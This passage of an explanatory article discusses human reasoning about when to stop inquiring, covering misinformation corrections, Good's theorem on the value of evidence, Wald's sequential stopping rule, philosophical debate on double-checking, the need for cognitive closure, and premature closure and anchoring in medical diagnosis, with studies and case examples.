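The warning and the writing task each left a little under half of the original shift. Reading arguments for the opposite view brought the average back to its starting point, but it may not have removed the effect of the false study. The new reasons to favour caution may only have balanced the old reasons to favour risk, and stronger arguments might have made participants too favourable to caution. The experiment was also a single session, with a median length of 23 minutes, so it can't show how long the effects of any of these methods last.

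It also helps to say exactly what was false. In their second study, with 439 students, Greenspan and Loftus compared the usual debriefing with a longer one that explained how memory errors happen and specifically mentioned the camera but not the jacket. The table shows how many of the students who initially accepted each false detail still accepted it about a week later.

| | Red jacket | Stolen camera |
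|--|--|--|
| No debriefing | 77% | 76% |
| Usual debriefing | 78% | 65% |
| Longer debriefing | 74% | 18% |

Students who read the longer debriefing learned about memory errors in general, but this made almost no difference to their memory of the jacket. Most of the benefit seems to have come from naming the false detail, so a general warning that "some of this was wrong" probably does little.

A correction to a news story can also give another cause for the event. If investigators find signs of arson at the warehouse, readers no longer need the flammable materials to explain the fire. Siebert and Siebert reviewed earlier research and found that corrections with an explanation work better than simple retractions. They recommend that the new explanation account for as much as the old one did.

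The evidence on detail is less consistent. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. But in the 2017 meta-analysis, false beliefs persisted more after more detailed corrections. Researchers may have written more detailed corrections for more stubborn beliefs, so this correlation doesn't show that detail does harm. The format of a correction seems to matter less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found little difference between formats in four experiments.

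*Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* reviews evidence that fact checks usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades or is undone when politicians and the media repeat the false claim. Repeating the correction helps, according to research that Greenspan and Loftus cite, so a single correction is unlikely to undo a false story that a newspaper printed for a week.

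## When to stop inquiring

Newspapers sometimes correct their reports, but a reader who waited for every possible correction would never conclude anything. People have to stop inquiring at some point, and they can stop too early or too late. Premature closure means ending an inquiry when gathering more evidence or thinking longer would have been worth the time and effort.

By this definition, a wrong conclusion isn't necessarily premature. Suppose someone sees a forecast with a 5% chance of rain, goes out without an umbrella and gets wet. They were wrong to think it would stay dry, but studying weather maps for an hour would have been too much effort to avoid so small a risk. A right conclusion can also be premature. Someone who buys a house without a survey may find that it is sound, but a survey costs little compared with a new roof, and the buyer couldn't have known it would find nothing.

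### Evidence that costs nothing

In the simplest case, evidence is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, people can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they choose. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson did so in a 1931 article.

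The result concerns expected utility, which is the average value of a choice's outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate it with a bet that gains $1 if the horse Red Rum wins and loses $1 otherwise. To add some numbers, suppose the bettor is 55% confident that Red Rum will win. The bet then has an expected value of 55 − 45 = 10 cents, while not betting is worth nothing.

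Before deciding, the bettor can hear a free tip, which is equally likely to be "win" or "lose". They would be 80% confident in the horse after "win" and 30% confident after "lose", so they would bet only after "win", with an expected gain of 60 cents. They have a 50% chance of hearing "win", so their expected gain with the tip is 30 cents. This is 20 cents more than the 10 cents they would expect from betting without it, so the tip is worth 20 cents to them.

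With a worse tipster, the two figures might be 60% and 50%. The bettor would gain 20 cents on average after "win" and nothing after "lose", whether or not they bet. The overall average is 10 cents, the same as without the tip.

The tip can't make the average lower, because someone who has heard it can still do whatever they would have done without it. In Good's proof, a person without the evidence has to pick a single act for all cases, while a person who has it can pick the best act for each possible result. Whatever the result, that act is at least as good as the single act would have been. The evidence adds value only if some result would change the person's choice.

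The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The person chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, both before and after looking.
- They revise their credences by Bayes' rule and expect to do so.
- Looking costs no money, time or missed opportunities, or anything else they care about.
- Looking doesn't affect the events that the choice depends on. (A bettor who upset the horse by inspecting it would violate this.)
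- The possible results don't overlap, and the person learns which one occurred.

Ahmed and Salow argue against the last assumption using the example of an unmarked clock. Its single hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59 here but not on the dial. A person who glances at the clock can locate the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

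Now suppose they can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, or the same for a bet on even. Before they look, each bet would lose them 10 cents on average, so they should buy neither. But if they look and the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so they become 67% confident that the number is even, buy the bet on even and lose 60 cents. If the number is even, they buy the bet on odd and lose 60 cents too. They can work this out beforehand, so they should refuse to look, even though looking is free.

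Someone who notices an urge to bet on even could infer that the number is odd. Ahmed and Salow answer this objection with a variant in which the person sees the hand for slightly longer, but not noticeably so, when it points to an odd number. The person then identifies odd numbers exactly but still thinks even numbers are probably odd. They always want to bet on odd, so they can't infer anything about the number from the urge, and they lose 10 cents on average.

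Another objection is that people don't spread their confidence evenly over the three positions. If they were 80% confident in the middle one, they would bet correctly, and looking would help. The clock example therefore relies on contested claims about what people learn from a glance. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz also rejects Good's conclusion as a general truth and examines the proof's assumptions. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is worthwhile when it lets you do that.

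In everyday life, the other assumptions are more likely to be false. Someone with confirmatory bias doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so more evidence can make them more confident in a mistaken belief. And gathering evidence almost always takes time, even if it only means reading a newspaper.

### How long to keep asking

When collecting evidence takes time or money, a person needs a rule for when to stop. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald set out a rule he had developed for quality control, where inspectors have to decide whether to accept a batch of goods without testing more items than necessary. The inspector multiplies the likelihood ratios of the results as they come in and stops when their product is large enough or small enough to decide.

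If every signal is equally strong, the rule is to stop when one side is ahead by a certain number of signals. Suppose Nadia comes to a fork where one path leads to the village, and she has no idea which. She can ask passers-by, who are each independently right 70% of the time. Each answer takes a minute.

One answer in favour of the left path gives odds of 7 to 3, or 70%. A lead of two gives odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5%, and a lead of three gives 343 to 27, or 92.7%. Nadia always stops at exactly the lead she has chosen, so her chance of a mistake is 30% with a lead of one, 15.5% with a lead of two and 7.3% with a lead of three.

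The average number of people she has to ask equals the right path's average final lead divided by its average gain per answer. Each answer adds one to that lead with probability 0.7 and subtracts one with probability 0.3, so the average gain is 0.4. If she stops when either path leads by three, the right path finishes three ahead 92.7% of the time and three behind 7.3% of the time. Its average final lead is therefore 2.56, and she asks an average of 2.56 / 0.4 = 6.4 people.

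Her total expected loss is the time she spends asking plus the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss from a mistake. The last three columns of the table show this total in minutes.

| Stop at a lead of | Chance of a mistake | People asked, on average | Mistake costs 10 minutes | Mistake costs 25 minutes | Mistake costs 50 minutes |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| One | 30% | 1.0 | **4.0** | 8.5 | 16.0 |
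| Two | 15.5% | 3.4 | 5.0 | **7.3** | 11.2 |
| Three | 7.3% | 6.4 | 7.1 | 8.2 | **10.1** |

If the wrong path is only a 10-minute detour, Nadia should follow the first person's advice. If it costs her 25 minutes, she should wait for a lead of two, and if it costs 50, for a lead of three. (A lead of four becomes worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than about 73 minutes. If it costs less than five, she may as well toss a coin.)

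Whether a conclusion is premature therefore depends on the decision it informs. If Nadia has asked one person and is 70% confident in the left path, she knows enough for a stroll. But if she has to catch the last bus and would lose 50 minutes by choosing the wrong path, deciding without asking anyone else would raise her expected loss from 10 minutes to 16, even if the left path turns out to be right.

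If she considers only whether the next answer alone is worth a minute, she will sometimes stop too early. After one person has said "left", a second "left" would only confirm her choice, and a "right" would leave her at 50%. Neither answer would give her a reason to switch, so by itself the second answer is worth nothing. But if a mistake would lose her 50 minutes, setting off at once loses her 15 minutes on average, while asking until one side leads by three takes only about 9, including the time spent asking.

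The rule saves time because Nadia asks more people only when the answers conflict. If she decided in advance to ask 11 people and follow the majority, she would be wrong 7.8% of the time. By waiting for a lead of three, she is wrong slightly less often and asks 6.4 people on average. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

All this assumes that Nadia knows how reliable passers-by are, that she hears them correctly, and that their answers are independent, as Ruth's signals were. If she misheard 30% of the answers that went against the path she favoured, as Rabin and Schrag's teacher misread evidence about her pupils, she would take the wrong path about 17% of the time instead of 7.3% with a lead of three.

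### Whether a believer can still inquire

The sequential test uses only credences and costs, but many philosophers think that outright belief has its own connection with stopping inquiry. In *Inquiry and Belief*, Friedman (2019) defends the view Staffel relied on, that it is incoherent to believe an answer to a question while still inquiring into it.

Friedman argues that people are inquiring when they are in a state of mind that aims at an answer, such as being curious or wondering. Friedman calls these states interrogative attitudes. Actions alone don't make someone an inquirer, because an actor preparing for a role could copy every movement of a detective investigating a robbery.

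Friedman then describes three versions of the fictional detective Inspector Morse investigating a doctor's murder. In the first, Morse has no idea who did it. He searches the scene, talks to witnesses and wonders who the killer was. In the second, Morse himself shot the doctor and goes through the same steps to avoid suspicion. In the third, an old enemy killed her and planted false memories that convince Morse he did it, and he too only pretends to investigate.

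Neither the second nor the third Morse seems to be wondering who killed the doctor, although the third has the wrong answer. Friedman accepts that someone can believe an answer and still wonder about the question, as when people know where their keys are but can't bring it to mind. But it is hard to imagine a person doing both in full awareness. It is also hard to imagine someone believing two contradictory claims in full awareness, and in that case the difficulty is a sign that the beliefs conflict. Friedman concludes that people ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it.

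This would explain why it sounds wrong to say "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor". It would also explain why someone who badly needs to catch a train, and so should check the timetable again, doesn't seem entitled to believe that the train leaves at seven.

The rule forbids only holding a belief while still inquiring into whether it is true. People may double-check a belief if they first suspend it, and they may keep it while collecting more evidence for another purpose, such as convincing a stubborn friend. The rule also doesn't require them to be certain before they believe something.

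In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard objects that people can check what they know without giving up the knowledge, even briefly. In one example, Riley, who is good at algebra problems, solves an equation in an exam and knows that x = 15, but puts 15 back into the equation to make sure. In another, Carla's research team knows from light microscopy that certain dense bodies exist in blood platelets, and looks for them again with an electron microscope, which works differently and would be open to different errors.

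Woodard lists six things people can gain by checking an answer they already know: certainty, knowledge that they know, more confidence, a belief that better withstands later evidence, more justification, and protection against other sources of error. If knowledge required all of these, people would know very little.

Woodard also describes two students in a maths exam. Alysha prepared well and finishes early enough to check her answers, while Brad has no time to check his. If checking an answer suspended knowledge of it, Alysha would temporarily not know answers that Brad still knew, just because she was more careful.

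A defender of Friedman's rule could say that Riley is asking a different question, such as "Do I know that x = 15?" Woodard replies that putting 15 into the equation tests whether x is 15. Someone can check an answer to learn that they know it, but they are still checking the answer.

Ordinary speech partly supports each side. "I know I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did" sounds confused, as Friedman's view predicts. But "I know I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking, just to be sure" sounds fine. The simplest explanation is that wondering requires an open question and checking doesn't. If so, Friedman is right about curiosity but wrong to treat it as part of every inquiry.

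Some philosophers hold that someone knows a claim only if it is rational for them to act as if it is true. Woodard considers LeBron, who believes that the train on platform A goes to Manhattan. Taking the wrong train would be only a little inconvenient, but checking would be even less so. He should check, but he wouldn't bother if he assumed he was right, so on this view he doesn't know where the train goes. Nadia could likewise know the way when she was out for a stroll but, with the same evidence, not know it when she had a bus to catch.

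Woodard replies that Riley and Carla would want to check even assuming they were right, because they want a stronger kind of support. This reply works less well for someone who goes back to check a front door they know they locked. Woodard accepts that if the principle holds, fewer people can rationally check what they know, though some still can.

The dispute matters less than it seems for when to stop inquiring, because both sides allow Nadia to ask another passer-by. They disagree about whether she has to suspend her belief while she does so. On Staffel's account, her credence would become transitional again. Friedman suggests that suspending belief may also protect people from confirmatory bias as they inquire. But in Rabin and Schrag's model, any leaning produces that bias, so a person who gives up a belief but stays 80% confident would gain little protection.

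### Checking too often

In *Checking Again* (2019), which predates Woodard's article, Friedman considers someone who turns off the stove, looks at the dial before leaving, goes back to feel whether the burner is cold, and then sends a neighbour and a friend to look. This obviously wastes time, but Friedman asks whether such endless checking is also a mistake in reasoning, given that the evidence keeps improving.

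According to Friedman, each check begins with suspending judgement and ends with believing again that the stove is off. This is often reasonable once, even for someone who knows the answer, because good thinkers review their beliefs. But evidence can become too strong to justify suspending judgement. If a guest has just been talking to Joe on the sofa and leaves the room to get snacks, it would be unreasonable for the guest to have no opinion about whether Joe is at the party. A person who keeps checking the stove eventually reaches a similar point, where their evidence no longer justifies the suspended judgement that another check requires.

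Friedman doesn't say where this point lies and thinks it may vary with the stakes. The argument also doesn't imply that people should avoid evidence. If the building superintendent happens to call and says the stove is off, the person can listen and become more confident. The argument is therefore compatible with Good's theorem, which implies that people should take in free evidence but not that they must treat the question as open.

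Woodard agrees that checking becomes irrational at some point, but can't explain this as Friedman does, because Woodard denies that people must suspend judgement in order to check. Both could accept an explanation that compares the time a check takes with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the stove is on, leaving it on would do damage worth 5,000 minutes of the owner's time, and a look takes a minute. The expected loss from not looking is five minutes, so a look is worthwhile. If a look would miss a stove that is on 1 time in 100, the chance that the stove is on after it looks off is about 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is then about three seconds, too little to justify another minute's check.

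This leaves out a point that Friedman's argument captures. A person with unlimited time would have no practical reason to stop checking the stove, but there would still be something odd about continuing to ask whether it was off.

### Why people stop early

Some people stop early because they find it unpleasant to have no answer. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, call this the need for cognitive closure, a desire for a definite answer, whatever it turns out to be. It differs from wishful thinking, in which someone wants a particular answer. Some people have a stronger need for closure than others, and circumstances can raise it in anyone.

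The need for closure makes people try to reach an answer as soon as possible, which Kruglanski and Webster call seizing, and then try to keep it, which they call freezing. Seizing affects how much evidence people take in before reaching a conclusion, and freezing affects how they treat later evidence.

In 1983, Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund tested the theory in experiments with time pressure. When participants had to hurry, their impressions of a person depended more on what they had learned first, and ethnic stereotypes had more influence on the marks they gave a pupil's essay. These effects were weaker when participants expected others to evaluate their judgements. The researchers also reported that time pressure strengthened anchoring, but that finding now looks doubtful given the later studies by Röseler and colleagues.

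Another experiment, by Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem in 1993, used noise to make thinking unpleasant. Participants discussed a legal case with a partner who tried to persuade them. Noise made participants harder to persuade if they had enough information beforehand to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they had too little. This matches the theory's prediction that people without an opinion seize on the one their partner offers, while people who already have one freeze on it.

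Hurry and noise also change how much inquiry is reasonable, so these results alone don't establish premature closure. Suppose Nadia would lose 50 minutes by taking the wrong path, but it is raining hard and each question now feels as bad as three minutes of walking. A mistake is then as bad as about 17 questions instead of 50, and following the first person's advice becomes just as good as waiting for a lead of two. A participant who thinks less beside a noisy machine may be weighing the same trade-off.

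Freezing is harder to defend in this way, because the participants already had their partner's arguments and only had to weigh them. Being in a hurry can justify reading less of a description of a person, but participants who have read all of it still make a mistake if they give the first facts more weight than equally informative later ones.

In *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, Webster and Kruglanski (1994) introduced a questionnaire to measure this need. It covers five aspects: desire for predictability, preference for order and structure, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. They tested it partly by comparing groups they expected to differ.

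These five may not belong together. A decisive person may settle questions quickly without being upset by ambiguity, while someone who hates ambiguity may put off a decision for weeks for fear of getting it wrong. The psychologist Steven Neuberg and colleagues argued in 1997 that the decisiveness questions measure something different from the rest. A high total score therefore doesn't show whether a person tends to stop early, resists changing their mind afterwards, or just likes order.

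### Discussing a problem before proposing solutions

If people cling to the first answer they reach, one remedy is to delay that answer. The psychologist Norman Maier told discussion groups not to propose solutions until they had discussed the problem as thoroughly as possible. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (Yudkowsky, 2007) popularized this advice among readers interested in rationality, quoting a description of Maier's work from a 1988 textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes.

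In the experiment Dawes describes, participants play a foreman and three assembly-line workers who rotate among three jobs. The most able worker, who is also the most dominant, likes rotating because it prevents boredom. The least able worker struggles with the harder jobs but goes along with the rotation. An efficiency expert recommends that they stop rotating and give the hardest job to the most able worker and the easiest to the least able, which would raise output by 20%. The group has to decide what to do.

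Groups without the rule immediately started arguing about whether productivity mattered more than the workers' freedom and relief from boredom. Groups with the rule were much more likely to find a compromise in which the two abler workers rotate between the harder jobs and the third keeps the easiest one. This raises output by 19%, nearly as much as the expert's solution, and still spares the ablest worker from boredom.

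The expert's recommendation makes the problem look like a choice between rotating and not rotating. A group that first asks what each worker wants is more likely to notice that only one has trouble with the difficult jobs. Dawes adds that people become emotionally attached to solutions they have suggested.

Maier's rule changes how a group uses its time but doesn't necessarily require more of it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried that the advice would lead to endless analysis. Another replied that how long to think about a problem and how to divide that time are separate questions, and that the rule concerns the second. A group with an hour to spend on a problem can therefore follow the rule with almost no extra time.

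The evidence for the rule is thin. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* repeats Dawes's account but gives no figures for how many groups found the compromise. One commenter couldn't find the passage in a copy of the book, or any publication by Maier that matched the description, though the search wasn't exhaustive. Another pointed to a 1967 review by Maier. The task also has a good compromise built into it, and groups following the rule would have less to discover in a problem with only two real options. Dawes used the rule with his own groups and thought it helped, but admitted he had no objective way to judge.

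Yudkowsky extends the advice to people thinking alone, suggesting that they delay the moment when they can guess what their answer will be. He cites a study in which 24 people predicted which of two options they would choose. On average they were 66% confident, so about eight should have chosen the other option, but only one did. He infers that once people can guess their answer, they have probably already decided.

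The result suggests that people are closer to a decision than they realise. But it doesn't show that they decided too early, since the 23 who stayed with their first preference may have been right to. The study also didn't compare them with people who tried to hold back an answer, so it can't show that holding back helps.

Holding back may also be difficult. Even when a group forbids its members to voice an answer, they can't easily stop one from coming to mind. The experiments with blurred pictures give another reason to doubt that holding back helps, since the early view seemed to hinder recognition whether or not viewers had made a guess.

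Some commenters suggest a more practical version. One learned on a training course to write down each early solution and return to the problem, so the idea is kept but the discussion stays on the problem. Another, who designs systems for clients, starts by asking them how they would know the problem was solved, and often repeats the question many times before anyone answers. The clients usually arrive with a solution in mind, and it often has nothing to do with the problem they describe.

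## Premature conclusions in medical diagnosis

Doctors have to decide many times a day when to stop inquiring. Hospitals record a nurse's or doctor's first impression and the times of test results, and researchers can find out weeks later what the patient really had. Few other fields offer all of this, which helps explain why medical diagnosis is the best-studied practical case of premature conclusions. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 25,000 studies of diagnostic bias.

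### Anchoring, premature closure and diagnostic momentum

*Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes a case in which clinicians settled on a diagnosis too early. A 61-year-old man went to his doctor with burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The doctor attributed the symptoms to peripheral neuropathy, a kind of nerve damage, and referred him to a foot specialist, whom he never saw. Over about two months he went back to his doctor four times and to urgent care twice, and the clinicians repeated the diagnosis each time. When he finally went to an emergency department, doctors found a completely blocked artery in his leg. They operated, but infections followed and he lost the leg above the knee.

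Doctors use "premature closure" to mean failing to consider other diagnoses after a first one comes to mind. The man's doctor seems not to have considered poor circulation, although Etchells cites a study that found it in 15% of primary care patients with foot pain. This medical sense is broader than the general one, because it applies whether or not further thought would have been worth the effort.

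The clinicians also anchored in the medical sense, keeping the first diagnosis even though the man's pain got worse and stayed in one foot, while neuropathy usually affects both. The diagnosis persisted when he went to urgent care, an example of diagnostic momentum, the tendency of a diagnosis to persist as patients move from one clinician to the next. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a recent review, cites the same pattern in emergency medicine, across both handovers and later visits.

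The terms overlap, and researchers disagree about how to distinguish them. Etchells treats confirmation bias, the habit of looking for information that fits one's first impression, as one cause of medical anchoring. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats the two as separate, on the grounds that an anchor affects the starting point and not the search for evidence. *Clarifying the muddle* reports that researchers have named more than a hundred biases in medicine. Different biases often look the same in a patient's records, because the records show only an early diagnosis that nobody changed.

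### Emergency patients with heart failure

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in the records of 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities from 2011 to 2018. All the patients had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and had come in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal.

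A triage nurse records the reason for each visit before the doctor sees the patient. In 4.1% of these visits, the nurse mentioned heart failure, for example by writing "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure) instead of just "SOB". The table compares visits with and without this mention, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and several signs of embolism.

| | Nurse mentioned heart failure | Nurse did not |
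|--|--|--|
| Doctors tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctors ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed at the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including at the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. In raw numbers, doctors found 2 of 43 embolisms during the visit if the nurse had mentioned heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 if the nurse had not.

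The study's design suggests that the note influenced the doctors. The nurse wrote the note first, so the doctor's opinion could not have shaped it. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor, so differences in how often doctors order tests can't explain the result.

The similar 30-day figures suggest that the note was little help in predicting who had an embolism. Nurses had mentioned heart failure for 3.8% of the patients diagnosed with an embolism within 30 days and 4.1% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of about 0.92. By Bayes' rule, a mention of heart failure should hardly have changed a doctor's estimate of the chance of an embolism, yet doctors tested about a third fewer of the patients whose notes included one.

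But nurses didn't label patients at random. The labelled patients had more hospital stays for heart failure in the previous year (0.9 on average, against 0.5). Fewer of them had a fast heart rate (14% against 21%) or low oxygen (7% against 13%), both of which can be signs of an embolism. Adjusting for such differences narrowed the gap in testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points, and a matched sample gave similar results. Doctors could still have noticed things missing from the data, such as whether a patient was coughing up blood. Some patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was back, so the doctor may have been responding to the patient rather than the note.

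Another weakness of the 30-day comparison is that it assumes an embolism diagnosed within 30 days was already present at the visit. Patients with worse heart failure may have spent more of the following weeks in a hospital bed, where clots can form, so fewer of their embolisms may have been present at the visit. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a rate about a fifth lower in the labelled group to one about a third higher.

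In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), Ly and Song reply to two critics. They agree that earlier research on anchoring used numbers, and that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful.

Even if the mention of heart failure caused the whole difference, it would explain few of the delays. If doctors had found the same share of embolisms at the visit in both groups, they would have found about 9 of the 43 instead of 2. Among patients whose notes didn't mention heart failure, doctors found 850 embolisms only after the visit. Ly and colleagues also think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

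### Experiments with misleading details

In a randomized experiment that Etchells describes, physicians who read about a patient with chest pain were 10% more likely to name coronary heart disease as their first impression if they also read that another doctor suspected it. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, found that a prior assessment influenced 124 medical providers and trainees, and that the effect did not vary significantly with training. Some of this influence is reasonable, since another clinician's opinion is usually evidence.

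Al Essa and colleagues gave 12 written cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. A detail that pointed to the wrong disease came at the start of the case, at the end, or not at all. In one case, the patient had cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, but an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier might suggest that the cancer had returned.

| Misleading detail | Accuracy | Chose a disease the detail suggested | Reading time per word |
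|--|--|--|--|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 seconds |
| At the start | 11% | 33% | 0.44 seconds |

Students read significantly faster than usual only when the detail came first. Al Essa and colleagues think these students accepted an early hypothesis and put less effort into the rest of the case, and they consider this the first direct measurement of premature closure. They acknowledge that the students may instead have read on mainly to confirm that hypothesis.

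Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, offers a simpler explanation. Students couldn't have known that the detail was misleading, so to them it was one more piece of evidence. A computer applying Bayes' rule would also have become more confident in the wrong disease. This explanation can't account for an effect of order, because the computer would reach the same answer wherever the detail appeared. But the evidence for such an effect is weak, since neither students' accuracy nor how often they chose the suggested disease differed significantly between the early and late versions.

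The students may also have rushed because they were told to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct". They scored only 27% even without a misleading detail, so many probably didn't know the diseases well. Al Essa and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which such details had no effect on doctors who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases.

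### A provisional diagnosis that became certain

Unlike the records and experiments, a case in Newman-Toker (2013), *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, follows a diagnosis over months. A previously healthy 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain that could have been cancer or an infection. A biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After consulting three groups of specialists, his doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis. They gave him steroids and another drug that suppresses the immune system, and he went home feeling better.

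Over the next month he stayed well, but repeat scans showed the masses growing. Because his symptoms had improved, the doctors slowly reduced the steroids. Another scan showed further growth. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and understand speech. A second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. He had surgery and chemotherapy but declined rapidly.

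A later review found that the clinicians had gradually stopped calling the diagnosis provisional in the notes and stopped thinking of it that way. The pathologist had been unsure about the first biopsy but had not made this clear enough to the treating team, and the team had not passed on its own doubts. In Staffel's terms, a transitional attitude had become a terminal one, although nobody had finished the reasoning.

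Newman-Toker considers vasculitis a reasonable working diagnosis, and thinks the doctors were right to treat the man at once because vasculitis can cause strokes. But they probably read too much into his improvement. Steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours, so he might well have felt better whether he had vasculitis or a tumour.

Suppose the doctors were 80% confident of vasculitis when he went home, and that the chance of improvement was 70% with vasculitis and 60% with a tumour. His improvement should have raised their confidence only to 82%. If growing masses were eight times as likely with a tumour as with vasculitis, the scans should then have lowered it to 37%, which is low enough to justify reconsidering the diagnosis.

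### How often reviewers find premature closure

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors and found faulty thinking in 74% of them and problems with the health system, such as poor communication, in 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Later work has tended to agree. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, an international study in which doctors explained their own mistakes, lists premature closure among the three most common categories.

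*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary patients instead of starting from known errors. Two doctors read the records of 347 adults who had stayed on general medical wards in five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%). In 40 of the 52, clinicians had missed the right diagnosis or been slow to consider it, and in 26 they had given too much weight to another diagnosis.

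The first figure isn't a count of premature closures, because a doctor can't consider a disease they don't know, however long they think. The errors also had an average of 6.7 contributing factors each, so correcting a single factor, such as the weight a doctor gave to a rival diagnosis, might not have prevented the error.

### Whether the label is hindsight

Dhaliwal's commentary *Premature closure?* (2017) urges caution about the label "premature closure". Experienced doctors often recognise a disease within moments and are usually right. Nobody calls those correct diagnoses premature, but reviewers tend to apply the label to the same way of thinking after a diagnosis has turned out to be wrong.

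Suppose doctors make 900 diagnoses quickly and get 5% of them wrong, then make 100 slowly and get 10% wrong because those cases are harder. Quick diagnoses account for 45 of the 55 errors, or 82%, even though they are right more often than the slow ones. A study of errors alone would therefore find that most followed quick diagnoses, whether or not more thought would have prevented them.

There is also good evidence that hindsight affects which biases physicians see in a diagnosis. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases in each from a list. The physicians picked an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong, but 1.75 when it implied that the diagnosis was right. Their agreement on which biases were present was close to zero.

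Even deciding whether an error occurred is difficult. Marx and colleagues report that two reviewers independently agreed on 86% of patients, but mostly that there was no error. Both identified an error in only 18 patients, and they settled 48 disagreements by discussion.

The objection is weaker against the other kinds of evidence. Ly and colleagues counted tests for every patient in their sample, whatever the outcome, and Al Essa and colleagues decided in advance who would see a misleading detail. Early information seems to influence diagnosis, but we can't use counts of past errors to determine how many errors it causes.

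The argument that an error is obvious only in hindsight is also more convincing for a first diagnosis than for its sixth repetition. When the man with the painful foot first saw his doctor, his pulses were normal and neuropathy was a plausible guess. By his last visit to urgent care, he had returned repeatedly with pain in only one foot, which clinicians could have known without knowing how the case would end.

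### Reflection, checklists and time-outs

Deliberate reflection is one of the better-supported ways to prevent such errors. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the steps. Doctors read the case and give a first diagnosis, then list the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. They then think of other diagnoses and make the same lists for each. For the man with the painful foot, the missing finding would have been pain in the other foot.

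These lists counter the common habit of looking for information that fits a first impression. In an experiment that Etchells cites, medical students mostly did this, and only 17% looked for findings that could distinguish between the main possibilities. Asking whether a sore foot also tingles, for example, does little to distinguish nerve damage from a blocked artery.

*Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed attempts to improve doctors' reasoning. Guided reflection and cognitive forcing, which prompts doctors to question a first diagnosis, helped most consistently. But *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies and found only a small average improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

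Some trials of tools to reduce cognitive bias have found no effect. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomised trial of SLOW, a mnemonic that prompts users to slow down and think about the case. Medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America worked through written cases designed to induce bias. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, the mnemonic made no difference to accuracy.

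A null result like this doesn't rule out a small benefit. If a tool raised accuracy from 60% to 65%, a trial would need roughly 1,500 independent diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Slowing down may also be the wrong goal. Staal, Alsma and colleagues, who studied how long 117 internal medicine residents took to reach a diagnosis, point out that slower reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate. Reflection also takes time, but it gives doctors a specific way to use that time.

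Teaching doctors to recognise biases seems to help least. Norman (2016) concludes that this training does not reduce errors, while helping doctors to reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits. This fits Zwaan and colleagues' finding, since doctors who can't agree on which biases are present will struggle to correct them.

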